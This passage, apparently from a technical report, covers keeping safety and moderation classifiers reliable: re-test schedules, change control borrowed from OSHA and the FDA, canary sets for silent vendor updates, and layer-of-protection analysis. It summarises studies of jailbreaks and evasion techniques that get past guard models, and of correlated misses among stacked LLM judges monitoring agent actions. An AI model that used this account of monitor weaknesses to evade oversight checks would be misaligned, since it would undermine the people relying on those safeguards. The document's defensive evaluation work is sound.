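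Relying on scheduled re-tests is much safer for gradual drift than for sudden falls, because detecting gradual drift a little late does limited damage. If the team notices the drift at month 12, recall is 0.84 and the service misses 1,600 harmful items a day, 100 more than its limit. Over the two months since the service first exceeded that limit, the excess adds up to about 3,000 items. A sudden fall to 0.80 just after a re-test would put the service 500 items a day over its limit, or about 45,000 by the next quarterly re-test.

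### Measured decay rates

The half point a month is an assumption. Very few published studies measure how fast a moderation or guard model declines, and the available results from 2025 and 2026 don't provide a monthly rate that a service could use.

The closest evidence comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which collected ten months of dated chatbot requests, both harmless ones and jailbreaks, and found that detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against newer attacks. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If both figures are averages over ten months and the gap grew steadily from zero, the detector without retraining lost about 0.7 percentage points of its detection rate a month. That is close to the rate assumed here, but the calculation is very rough, and jailbreaks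 may change faster or slower than abusive posts.

Studies of hate speech detection cover a longer period. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on material from 2017 to 2022 and found that most became worse at recognising hateful content and better at recognising harmless content. Results varied a lot from year to year. One moderation API had an F1 score of about 0.06 on hateful content from both 2017 and 2022, with scores between 0.02 and 0.13 for the years in between. A linear trend fitted to such results would be a poor guide to the next year's score. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes over time, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 that found that performance dropped sharply on material far from the training period.

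*DriftGuard* (2026) tested a toxicity model on successive periods of Civil Comments, a collection of public comments from news sites. The measured risk of missing toxic comments rose by 0.0123. The alarm for overall changes in the inputs did not go off, but a separate alarm for identity-related harm did. If the rise in risk meant a loss of 1.2 points of recall, a re-test with 250 items would be unlikely to detect it.

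New threats can also arrive in clusters. The security company Sangfor deployed a guard model on 30 March 2026. By June, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) had selected six threats that were getting past it. Three were new jailbreak techniques, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three were kinds of harm that nobody had trained the model to handle, such as help with gambling, so it would probably have missed them from the start. The selection doesn't show how much overall recall fell, but several separate weaknesses appeared within three months.

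Two more striking results are less relevant to choosing a re-test interval. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public benchmarks to 33.8% on new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. These drops are differences between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, not changes over time, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of decline. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier's AUC fell over 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter kept it much steadier. But that classifier predicted which questions would attract interest on an online forum, and popularity probably changes faster than most definitions of harm.

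### Adding event triggers

A calendar handles gradual drift reasonably well, but sudden falls often follow events that the service knows about. The owner can therefore list the events that lead to an extra re-test and set a deadline for each:

| Event | What the team tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | A random sample of passed items from the period since the change | One week |
| New language or market | 250 harmful items in each new language or written form | Before launch |
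| News crisis | Fresh posts about the event, in the affected languages | 48 hours, then again after two weeks |
| Serious incident | Items similar to the one that got through, on the full production path | Three days |
| Vendor notice of a new version | The frozen set, sealed items and fresh live samples | Before the new version handles live traffic, if the vendor allows it |

We chose the deadlines for the example service. The incident row follows process-industry practice, in which the person responsible for a safety system reviews the records after every real activation to see whether anything failed. A classifier has to act thousands of times a day, so its team can review only the serious misses this way.

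A team can estimate the benefit of a trigger with the same formula as the interval. In the invented record of 20 past incidents, the re-test would have revealed 12, and five of those came from model updates. A trigger helps only with updates the vendor announces. If the vendor announces every update and the team re-tests within a week, those five incidents would stay hidden for at most a week instead of an average of six and a half. The time below standard from breaches that the re-test can reveal would fall from 11 days a year to about 7, the same improvement as testing every two months instead of every three.

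Triggered re-tests can't replace scheduled ones, because gradual drift may never cause an event that anyone notices. A triggered re-test also shouldn't postpone the next scheduled one unless it covers everything in the standard. Otherwise, repeated re-tests after crises in English could leave a service's other languages untested for twelve months.

For the example service, a sensible schedule is to keep re-testing quarterly, but to re-test monthly after any confirmed breach until three tests in a row show that the classifier meets the standard. The owner could consider half-yearly re-tests after two years without a breach, if the measured decline is clearly below a quarter of a point a month and the vendor has kept the same model throughout. The interval between re-tests should not exceed six months, however good the results are.

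## Controlling retraining, threshold changes and vendor updates

Some events that call for an extra re-test are changes the service makes itself, such as moving the threshold, retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. The service's engineers can test each change before it affects any posts. Chemical plants have a procedure for this called management of change, in which staff assess, test, approve and record a change before it takes effect.

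### The process-safety rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the procedure at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule is online in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any change, the employer has to address five points:

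- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who must authorise it

The employer must tell affected staff, including contractors, about the change and train them before the changed part of the plant starts up. It must also update its safety information and operating procedures. If a modification is large enough to alter the safety information, the employer must hold a safety review before start-up to confirm that the equipment matches its design and that the procedures and training are in place.

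Temporary changes tend to become permanent, so an engineer who raises a classifier's threshold during an outage should have to enter an end date. The software should restore the old value on that date unless the owner extends the change.

Staff changes can need the same review. A 2009 OSHA memorandum describes when employers must review personnel changes this way, and mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts can all qualify, according to *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. For a content service, replacing the company that supplies its reviewers changes the barrier even if the model stays the same. Meta's loss of Hebrew-speaking reviewers before May 2021 was a change of this kind.

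### What counts as replacement in kind

OSHA's rule exempts replacements in kind, which it defines as replacements that satisfy the design specification. A plant can swap a worn valve for one of the same size, material and pressure rating without a review, but a separate clause requires the employer to make sure spare parts suit the process.

The exemption is hard to apply to a model, because two models can meet the same specification and still behave differently. Suppose a new version of the example classifier also has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but only half of its misses are items the old version also missed. The service still misses 1,000 harmful items a day, but the old version would have caught 500 of them. Those 500 could all be threats, or all be in Tamil. The backup classifier, which caught 60% of the old version's misses, may catch a smaller share of the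 new version's.

The safest rule is to accept a replacement as in kind only if it is an exact copy with the same weights, threshold and preprocessing, such as the same classifier moved to a new server. The team can confirm this by comparing the files and running the frozen set, where every verdict should match and every score should agree to about three decimal places. This check matters because engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision to run it on cheaper hardware, which changes the scores slightly. A vendor's "drop-in replacement" is a new model, so it needs a test.

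### Matching the test to the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. As Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises it, such a device can change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails, control logic or user interface. The list for a safety classifier is similar:

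| Change | What can go wrong | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Recall or the false-positive rate goes outside its limits | Apply the new threshold to the saved scores of labelled items |
| Policy text or prompt | The model applies a new rule too widely, or an old rule less well | Items for the new rule, plus the frozen set with labels updated to the new policy |
| Retraining on new data | Recall improves on one harm and falls on another | Frozen set, sealed items and fresh live samples, with results for each language |
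| Base model | Any part of the classifier's behaviour changes, including what a score means | New threshold, full re-test, attack list and a check of independence from the backup |
| Preprocessing, such as language detection or image resizing | Items reach the model damaged or not at all | Seeded items through the whole production path, in every format and language |
| Vendor version | The same as for a base model, but the service may not know what changed | The same as for a base model, plus a trial on live traffic |
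| Reviewers or their instructions | Reviewers release items the classifier caught | Items with known answers in the review queue |

Preprocessing changes are probably the easiest to overlook, because the engineers who make them may not think of preprocessing as part of the classifier. For instance, developers who use OpenAI's language models can now request moderation scores together with a generated answer. OpenAI warns that if moderation fails, the result can contain an error instead of scores. If a service switched to this method and its code treated a missing score as zero, every item whose check failed would be let through.

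A new model usually needs a new threshold, so the team should test and release the two together. It should make other changes one at a time so that it can tell which one caused a fall in recall.

### A threshold change worked through

Suppose the example service's reviewers can't keep up, and their manager asks for a higher threshold. The new value would halve the false-positive rate to 0.25%, but recall would fall to 0.84:

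| Per day | Current threshold | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 49,950 | 24,975 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 8,400 |
| All flags | 58,950 | 33,375 |
| Precision | 15% | 25% |
| Misses | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Recall would be below the floor of 0.85, and the service would exceed its limit of 1,500 misses a day. But a dashboard based on flags would make the change look like a success, because the reviewers' workload would fall by 43% and precision would rise.

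The team can work out most of this from its logs. Raising the threshold releases only items that score between the old and new values, and reviewers have already checked all of those. There are 25,575 such items a day, about 600 of them harmful. A week of logs would contain about 4,200 harmful items, enough to measure the extra misses to within about 3%, apart from reviewer errors. Lowering the threshold is harder to assess, because nobody has labelled the additional items it would flag.

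The change record can follow OSHA's five points:

| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Reviewers exceed the 4-hour limit on busy days; the change removes 25,575 flags a day |
| Effect on safety | 600 more misses a day; recall of 0.84, below the floor |
| Procedures | New staffing plan for reviewers; new alarm levels for the drift monitor, because the flag rate will fall |
| Time period | Permanent |
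| Authorisation | Owner, after the independent verifier has checked the figures. Refused |

As a compromise, the owner could suggest having the backup classifier check the items between the two thresholds and releasing only those it also passes. If the backup catches 60% of the 600 harmful items, as it does for the main classifier's other misses, total misses rise to 1,240 and recall is about 0.876. Reviewers would still be spared most of the false flags, unless the backup also falsely flags these items.

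The service would save on reviewing but spend more on testing. A recall of 0.876 is so close to the floor that the team would need about 1,100 harmful test items, instead of 280, to have an 80% chance of showing that the service meets its standard.

### Classifiers built on another model's embeddings

Some safety classifiers are small models that take a large language model's embeddings as input. If another team updates the large model, the classifier receives different numbers for the same post, even though nobody has changed the classifier.

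In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of update. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen language models. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 70% of the comments, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier. In some runs they added random noise, and in others they shifted every embedding in the same direction or rotated them all.

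On the original embeddings, the classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. A noise level (σ) below 0.01 had little effect, but above 0.02 the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8.

A logistic regression calculates w·z + b, where z is the embedding and w and b come from training. The sign of the result gives the verdict, and its size gives the confidence. Noise ε in the embedding adds w·ε to the result, which can flip the sign but doesn't systematically reduce the size, so confidence stays high.

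A monitor that tracks average confidence could therefore miss the failure, but reviewers would notice it. If a classifier with an AUC of 0.50 still flagged 58,950 items a day at the example service, only about 59 of them would be harmful, compared with 9,000 before. A service that blocks items without human review would not get this warning.

The experiment has several weaknesses:

- The noise is much larger than "1–2%" suggests. σ applies to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so at σ = 0.02 the noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 60% of the embedding's own length. This turns the embedding by about 31°, whereas the abstract says about 1°.
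- The collapse under a uniform shift is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding should change all the classifier's scores by almost the same amount. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so it should barely change.
- The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models are harder to safeguard, but it compares a tuned model of 4 billion parameters with an untuned one of 0.6 billion. The difference in size could also explain the result.

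Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, and that nobody knows how large those changes usually are. The study therefore doesn't establish how much drift is safe.

Its main recommendation, to retrain the classifier whenever the underlying model changes, is still sensible. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position in an embedding for the same thing, so a classifier trained on one model's embeddings can't be expected to work on the other's. After a light update, the old classifier may still work as well as before, and the team can check by running it on embeddings of the frozen set computed with the new model.

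### Detecting silent updates

Silent updates attracted wide attention in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT behaved differently on the same tasks. The result is now historical, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of March 2026 for the March version of GPT-4 and October 2026 for the June version.

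The easiest way to detect a silent update is with a canary set, a fixed list of items that the team sends to the classifier every day to see whether the scores change. The example standard already requires daily test items in each language and medium, so the team only has to save the exact scores and compare them. These scores should barely vary unless the model changes. If an update noticeably changes the scores of 2% of items, a set of 240 items, ten for each language, has a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁴⁰).

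Some canary items should score close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the verdict. The team should run the set several times before relying on it, to learn how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. None of the canary items should come from the sealed test set.

A change in the canary scores, like a drift alarm, should lead to a re-test. Suppose a silent update lowers recall to 0.80, and the team takes a day to notice and a week to confirm it. The service misses about 8,000 extra harmful items in that time. Without the canary set, the team wouldn't discover the update until the next quarterly re-test, six and a half weeks later on average, and the service would miss about 45,000 extra items.

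### Version pinning and forced retirement

A service can avoid many silent updates by pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest one. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists one dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and an alias, omni-moderation-latest, that points to it. Both names give the same scores as long as this is the only version. When OpenAI points the alias to a new version, only services that request omni-moderation-2024-09-26 will keep the old model.

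An alias's name doesn't guarantee much. OpenAI lists two aliases for its previous moderation model, one ending in "stable" and one ending in "latest", as pointing to the same version, 007.

Pinning also works only until the vendor retires the version. OpenAI announced on 28 April 2025 that it would retire its previous moderation model, and it removed version 007 and both aliases six months later. The recommended replacement, omni-moderation, used a different base model, GPT-4o, and newly calibrated scores, as OpenAI had said when it released the model. Customers couldn't assume their old thresholds would give the same recall.

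OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Omni-moderation is not on the current list of planned retirements. The notice periods cover only retirement, so they don't guarantee any warning before an alias moves to a new version.

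The same policy affects other parts of a classifier's test programme:

- A classifier that a service has fine-tuned from one of OpenAI's models stops working when OpenAI retires the base model.
- OpenAI will close its hosted evaluation platform on 30 November 2026. A team that keeps its frozen set and past results there has to move them.
- The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5 in June 2026 and first recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that used GPT-5 to label samples and tested the first replacement early may have to decide whether to test again.

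Google's Perspective API, the toxicity detector that did best on Turkish in the HateDay study, is closing. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that it will not directly help customers migrate. Jigsaw also stopped considering requests for higher usage limits after February 2026, so customers who want to run a large sample through Perspective before it closes have to do so within their existing limits. The sample is worth collecting because nobody will be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on new items after the closure.

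A contract can give the service more protection. For the example service, the owner could ask for these terms:

- 90 days' written notice before any change to the model, including a change to what an alias points to
- access to both versions throughout the notice period
- a description of what changed, including the base model, the categories and the calibration of the scores
- the right to return to the old version for 30 days after the switch
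- notice on the same day if the vendor has to make an urgent security fix

OSHA's rule gives contractors a similar duty to tell the employer about unique hazards their work creates. It also requires the employer to review a contractor's safety record before hiring it. A service could likewise ask a vendor how often it has changed its models and how much notice it gave. Customers of a free product, such as OpenAI's moderation service, probably have little power to negotiate, so they need a canary set and a tested backup even more.

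### Introducing a new version

The safest way to try a new version is shadow running, in which the old version continues to make every decision while the new one scores the same live traffic and the team saves the results. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this method, as "shadow deployment", among the ways the FDA might accept to confirm that a device works in practice.

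Shadow running also needs relatively few labels, because the difference in recall depends only on items where the versions disagree. Suppose each day the new version passes 700 harmful items that the old one flags, and flags 500 harmful items that the old one passes. Reviewers already check everything the old version flags, so they can count the 700. The 500 are among, say, 15,500 items that only the new version flags.

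The team labels a fifth of these, or 3,100 items, and should find about 100 harmful ones. The estimate for the full group is then 500, plus or minus about 90. Recall has fallen by about two percentage points (200 items in 10,000), with a margin of about one point for that day's traffic. Labeling takes about 5% of the reviewers' daily capacity. A test on separate harmful items would need about 1,470 to detect a fall of this size.

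The result only compares the new version with the old one. If the old version's recall was 0.90, the new version's is about 0.88. The comparison doesn't reveal harmful items that both versions miss, so the team still needs the re-test.

After shadow running, the new version should start with a small share of accounts. Suppose a fault that shadow running didn't reveal lowers its recall on live traffic to 0.80. At 1% of traffic, reviewers would confirm about 80 harmful flags a day instead of 90, and it would take five or six days to distinguish this drop from normal variation. During that time, the service would miss about ten extra harmful items a day, compared with 1,000 after a full release. At 10% of traffic, the drop would be clear within a day.

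The service should assign accounts, not individual posts, to the new version. Otherwise a user could repost a blocked item until the more lenient version scored it.

Before the release, the owner should write down what result will trigger a rollback to the old version. For example, the service could roll back if accounts on the new version produce 10% fewer confirmed harmful flags than an equal number of accounts on the old one. The team should store the old model, threshold, prompt and preprocessing code together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. The team should also practise a rollback, as it would any other compensating measure.

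A rollback doesn't remove the harmful items that the faulty version let through. The service should use the old version to recheck everything the faulty one allowed and send any new flags to reviewers. If the vendor has already retired the old version, the service has to use the backup classifier instead.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A full review of every change would slow the updates that keep a classifier current. The FDA faced the same problem with AI medical devices, because manufacturers may need to retrain a model several times after the agency has cleared it. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan to get approval for future changes before making them.

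FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. The method section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to the headings in the December 2024 edition.

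The approval has limits. The FDA recommends that each plan include a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Healthcare Dive notes that changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The agency has already authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes. Its guidance explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). EU law makes a similar distinction through its concept of a substantial modification.

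The example service could adopt a small plan of the same kind:

| Change | Approved in advance if | Needs a full review if |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The false-positive rate stays between 0.4% and 0.6%, and the lower bound on recall is at least 0.85 | Either figure is outside its limit |
| Monthly retraining | The base model and policy stay the same, and the new version passes the frozen and sealed sets | The base model changes, or the training adds a language |
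| Additions to the prompt | They name new code words for harms the policy already covers | They add a new kind of harm |

The plan should compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed reference, such as the launch version. If the only rule were that recall may fall by at most one percentage point per update, five updates could all pass while recall fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

An internal plan protects less than the FDA's because the company approves its own changes. Giving the independent verifier a veto over the plan would help. The veto matters most for the plan's limits, since the team that wants to retrain the model has a reason to make those limits generous.

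The plan can cover only known changes. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper considers a similar problem with medical devices built on another company's model. It suggests that monitoring may have to cover that foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper sets no requirements. For the example service, any change that the canary set detects without prior notice from the vendor should count as outside the plan, even if the first test results look better than before.

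## Deciding whether the classifier counts as an independent protection layer

Under the rules used in process plants, the example classifier doesn't qualify as an independent protection layer (IPL) for its traffic as a whole, although it could for some narrow kinds of harm. This matters because once the classifier has a standard, regular re-tests and change control, somebody will want to use it in a risk calculation. They will argue that if it stops 90% of harmful items, the other safeguards only have to deal with the remaining 10%. Plant operators routinely make such claims, but only for safeguards that qualify as IPLs.

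### How layer of protection analysis works

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, published the first textbook on the method in 2001. The analyst chooses one consequence and one scenario that leads to it, estimates how often the initiating event occurs, and multiplies by the PFD of each layer that qualifies for credit:

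accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

If the result is above the frequency the company can tolerate, the plant needs another layer.

Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, give an example in which a feed drum could rupture if the pumps tripped and hot liquid flowed back from a high-pressure reactor:

| Item | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
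| The feed pumps trip by mistake | 0.1 a year | Initiating event |
| Automatic valve that stops the reverse flow | 0.1 | Credited |
| Two relief valves, either of which is enough | 0.001 | Credited |
| Two check valves in the main line | No credit | Nobody inspects or tests them |
| Operators | No credit | The drum could rupture within seconds |
| Normal control system | No credit | It would act in the wrong direction |

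The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The company's limit for an accident likely to kill someone is once in 10,000 years, so it needs no further layer. The check valves would probably help in a real accident, but the analysis excludes them because the plant has no evidence that they work.

For the example service, the same calculation gives 10,000 harmful items a day × 0.10 = 1,000 misses a day, compared with a tolerable 1,500. Justifying 0.10 as the classifier's miss rate is harder than doing the calculation.

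### The criteria for credit

CCPS defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, independently of the initiating event and of the other layers. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by a process-safety consultancy, explains the usual criteria. The main ones are:

- Specific: the layer is there to prevent or limit this particular scenario, and it works well enough and fast enough to do so.
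- Independent: neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer can disable it.
- Dependable: it achieves the PFD the company claims for it.
- Auditable: tests and records can confirm that it does.

CCPS's list of seven attributes also includes management of change and access security, meaning controls that prevent unauthorised changes. A safeguard can meet the criteria in one scenario and fail them in another, so a plant assesses a device separately for each scenario before giving it credit.

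An independent protection layer must usually reduce risk at least tenfold, which means its probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be at most 0.1. Bridges and Casarez apply this minimum to people as well as equipment. If a plant claims a PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, its records must show that operators responded correctly and in time in 90% of drills.

William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of LOPA's originators, find that many companies take a PFD from a published list and never check it on their own equipment. Their 2026 paper with Massello, *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, uses relief valves as an example. In studies by several companies, the relief valve itself had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02, but the chance that someone had left a shut-off valve next to it closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even where the shut-off valve was tagged open. The committee that wrote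 CCPS's 2015 guidelines on initiating events and IPLs therefore set the PFD of this arrangement at 0.1 until a site can prove a lower error rate or install something more reliable. For a safety classifier, the vendor's published recall is equivalent to the PFD from the list.

### The example classifier against the criteria

The classifier meets the specificity criterion only for the harms, languages and media in its performance standard. The standard has to define each harm narrowly, because miss rates can differ widely between kinds of violation. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of one kind and 46% of another.

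Bridges and Casarez rule out credit for a protection layer whenever the initiating event can disable it. Deliberate evasion does this, because someone who rewords a post until it gets through has selected an item the classifier misses. When an ordinary user posts something abusive without thinking about the classifier, the event is independent of the classifier.

A chatbot has a similar problem if the classifier that checks its answers is built on the same base model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that even models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, which makes it hard to ensure that a guardrail is independent of the model it guards.

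**Dependable.** At its best, the classifier has a miss rate of exactly 0.10, which leaves no margin. It also spends an estimated 11% of the time below standard. If its miss rate is 0.30 during those periods, the average is

0.89 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.30 = 0.122

so it fails. With a milder breach, at a miss rate of 0.20, the average is still 0.111. To average 0.10 despite the worse breaches, the classifier would need a miss rate of about 0.075 the rest of the time.

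The whole barrier performs worse than the classifier alone. Bridges and colleagues insist that a PFD cover everything that can stop the layer from working, including bypasses and human error. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of the harmful items the classifier flags, the barrier stops 0.878 × 0.95, or 83.4%, of harmful items, and its average miss rate is 0.166. This reduces the number of harmful items reaching viewers sixfold, to about 1,660 a day.

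Although LOPA works in powers of ten, 0.122 should not be rounded to 0.1. An operator who succeeded in 87.8% of drills would fail the 90% rule, and rounding in the plant's favour at every layer would compound the error. The performance standard's recall floor of 0.85 also allows a miss rate of 0.15, so the classifier can meet the standard all year without ever providing a tenfold reduction.

To reliably show that its miss rate is below 0.10, a classifier also needs a true miss rate well below that. In a test with 250 harmful items, it can miss at most 16 if the one-sided 95% upper bound is to stay below 0.10. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of just over 0.05. Even in English, the language with the best result in the annex to the example standard, the classifier missed 19 of 250 items, which is too many to pass.

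The classifier does best on **auditability**, because an auditor would ask for its re-tests, sealed items and change records. The records must also identify the model that produced each result. In a study of AI safety checks, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested one model by an alias and found that an older version had answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the substitution was visible only in the field that recorded which model was served. A classifier whose vendor can replace the model without notice also fails on access security and management of change.

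### What shared failures do to two classifiers

One remedy is to add the backup classifier permanently. If each classifier misses 10% of what it should catch and their misses are independent, only 1% (0.10 × 0.10) gets past both.

Reliability engineers allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable the other one. In its simplest form, for two components with the same failure probability p, the chance that both fail is

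βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared failures and the second is the coincidences among the rest. If 30% of failures share a cause, the result is 0.3 × 0.10 + (0.7 × 0.10)² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Missed by both | Combined reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 1.8% | 55-fold |
| 30% | 3.5% | 29-fold |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19-fold |
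| 100% | 10.0% | 10-fold |

Even a modest β matters because shared failures quickly outweigh coincidental ones. Improving both classifiers also helps less than it would if they failed independently. If β stays at 30% and each classifier halves its miss rate to 5%, the combined rate falls from 3.5% to 1.6%, whereas with independent failures it would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

The example service's backup catches 60% of the main classifier's misses, so 4% of harmful items get past both. If the backup also misses 10% of harmful items on its own, this corresponds to a β of about 36%. As a second layer, the backup reduces misses by a factor of 2.5, far short of the tenfold minimum.

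Drift adds another dependence, even between classifiers whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a change in traffic puts both below standard during the same 11% of the time, when each has a miss rate of 0.30 instead of 0.10. Their combined miss rate is then 0.89 × 0.01 + 0.11 × 0.09, or 1.9%. Multiplying their average miss rates, 0.122 × 0.122, underestimates it at 1.5%.

According to Primatech, a plant using LOPA should credit only one of the layers that share a cause of failure, and the cautious choice is the one with the highest PFD. Bridges and colleagues say that a plant with dependent layers can't use LOPA and needs an event tree or a fault tree, which models the shared causes explicitly. They also describe companies that divided one safety system into two on paper to get a lower PFD, although both halves used the same control logic. Running one language model with two different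 prompts and counting it as two layers would be the same mistake.

### How often models fail together

Yang's study is the most direct evidence on stacked safety checks. It covers 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, of which 560 should have been blocked. Four of the five checks were language-model judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed text patterns.

Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This overlap corresponds to a β of about 46% in the beta-factor formula. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

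Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Under the stricter scoring, which counts passing an action to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different vendors had no clear advantage.

However, the rules missed 52.9% of the third set of test actions, which covered cloud services and other subjects the rules weren't written for. Developers had tuned or patched the rules with the other two sets. A layer can make completely different mistakes from its partner and still stop only half of what its partner misses.

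A layer's own miss rate is also a poor measure of how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that the original rules and a set of three judges, used together, would have missed. This supports the check in the example standard that runs known misses through the backup.

These results don't prove that rules and models fail independently. Yang set limits before collecting most of the data and tested formally for independence, but the tests failed to establish it, in most cases because there were too few joint misses. The study also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, then look for a version that the judge also passes.

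Studies of other tasks support the finding that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A service that replaces both its classifiers with the best available models may therefore get fewer misses from each, but the two classifiers' misses may overlap more.

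*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three vendors' models on 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an answer wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

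None of these figures can serve as a β for a safety classifier. Rates of agreement on a wrong option don't carry over when the only verdicts are harmful and harmless, because two classifiers that both miss an item always give the same wrong answer. Any one layer can also stop an item without a vote from the others. A system that blocks whatever any classifier flags might catch more harmful items, since at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but it could also block more harmless ones. Fifteen classifiers with a false-positive rate of 0.5% each could wrongly flag up to 7.5% of harmless items, or about 750,000 a day at the example service.

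### Repeated attempts and constant demand

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) applies to demands that arrive rarely and at random. A stuck shutdown valve doesn't make a gas leak more likely, but harmful posts can become more common once people learn that a classifier is missing them.

People can also try again. If each try has a chance m of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ:

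| Miss rate per try | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 66% | 97% |

With a miss rate of 0.10 per try, the example classifier therefore has a 65% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries ten times. The third row shows the miss rate that the example standard allows on its list of evasion tricks. To provide a tenfold reduction against ten tries, the classifier would need a miss rate of about 1% per try.

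Real tries aren't independent. Reposting exactly the same item should produce the same verdict, so repetition alone doesn't help an attacker, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure and does better than the table shows. Suspending an account after three blocked posts lowers the chance of getting a post through to 27% per account, though someone who can easily open new accounts can start again.

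Under constant demand, even with 10,000 items a day, the expected number of misses is still the number of harmful items multiplied by the average miss rate. However, the annual average can meet the tolerable frequency even when most of the harm occurs in a few bad weeks.

### Functional-safety standards on AI

The main authority for refusing to credit the classifier as an independent protection layer is IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. For functions that are rarely called on, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0.01 and 0.1, and SIL 2 means one between 0.001 and 0.01.

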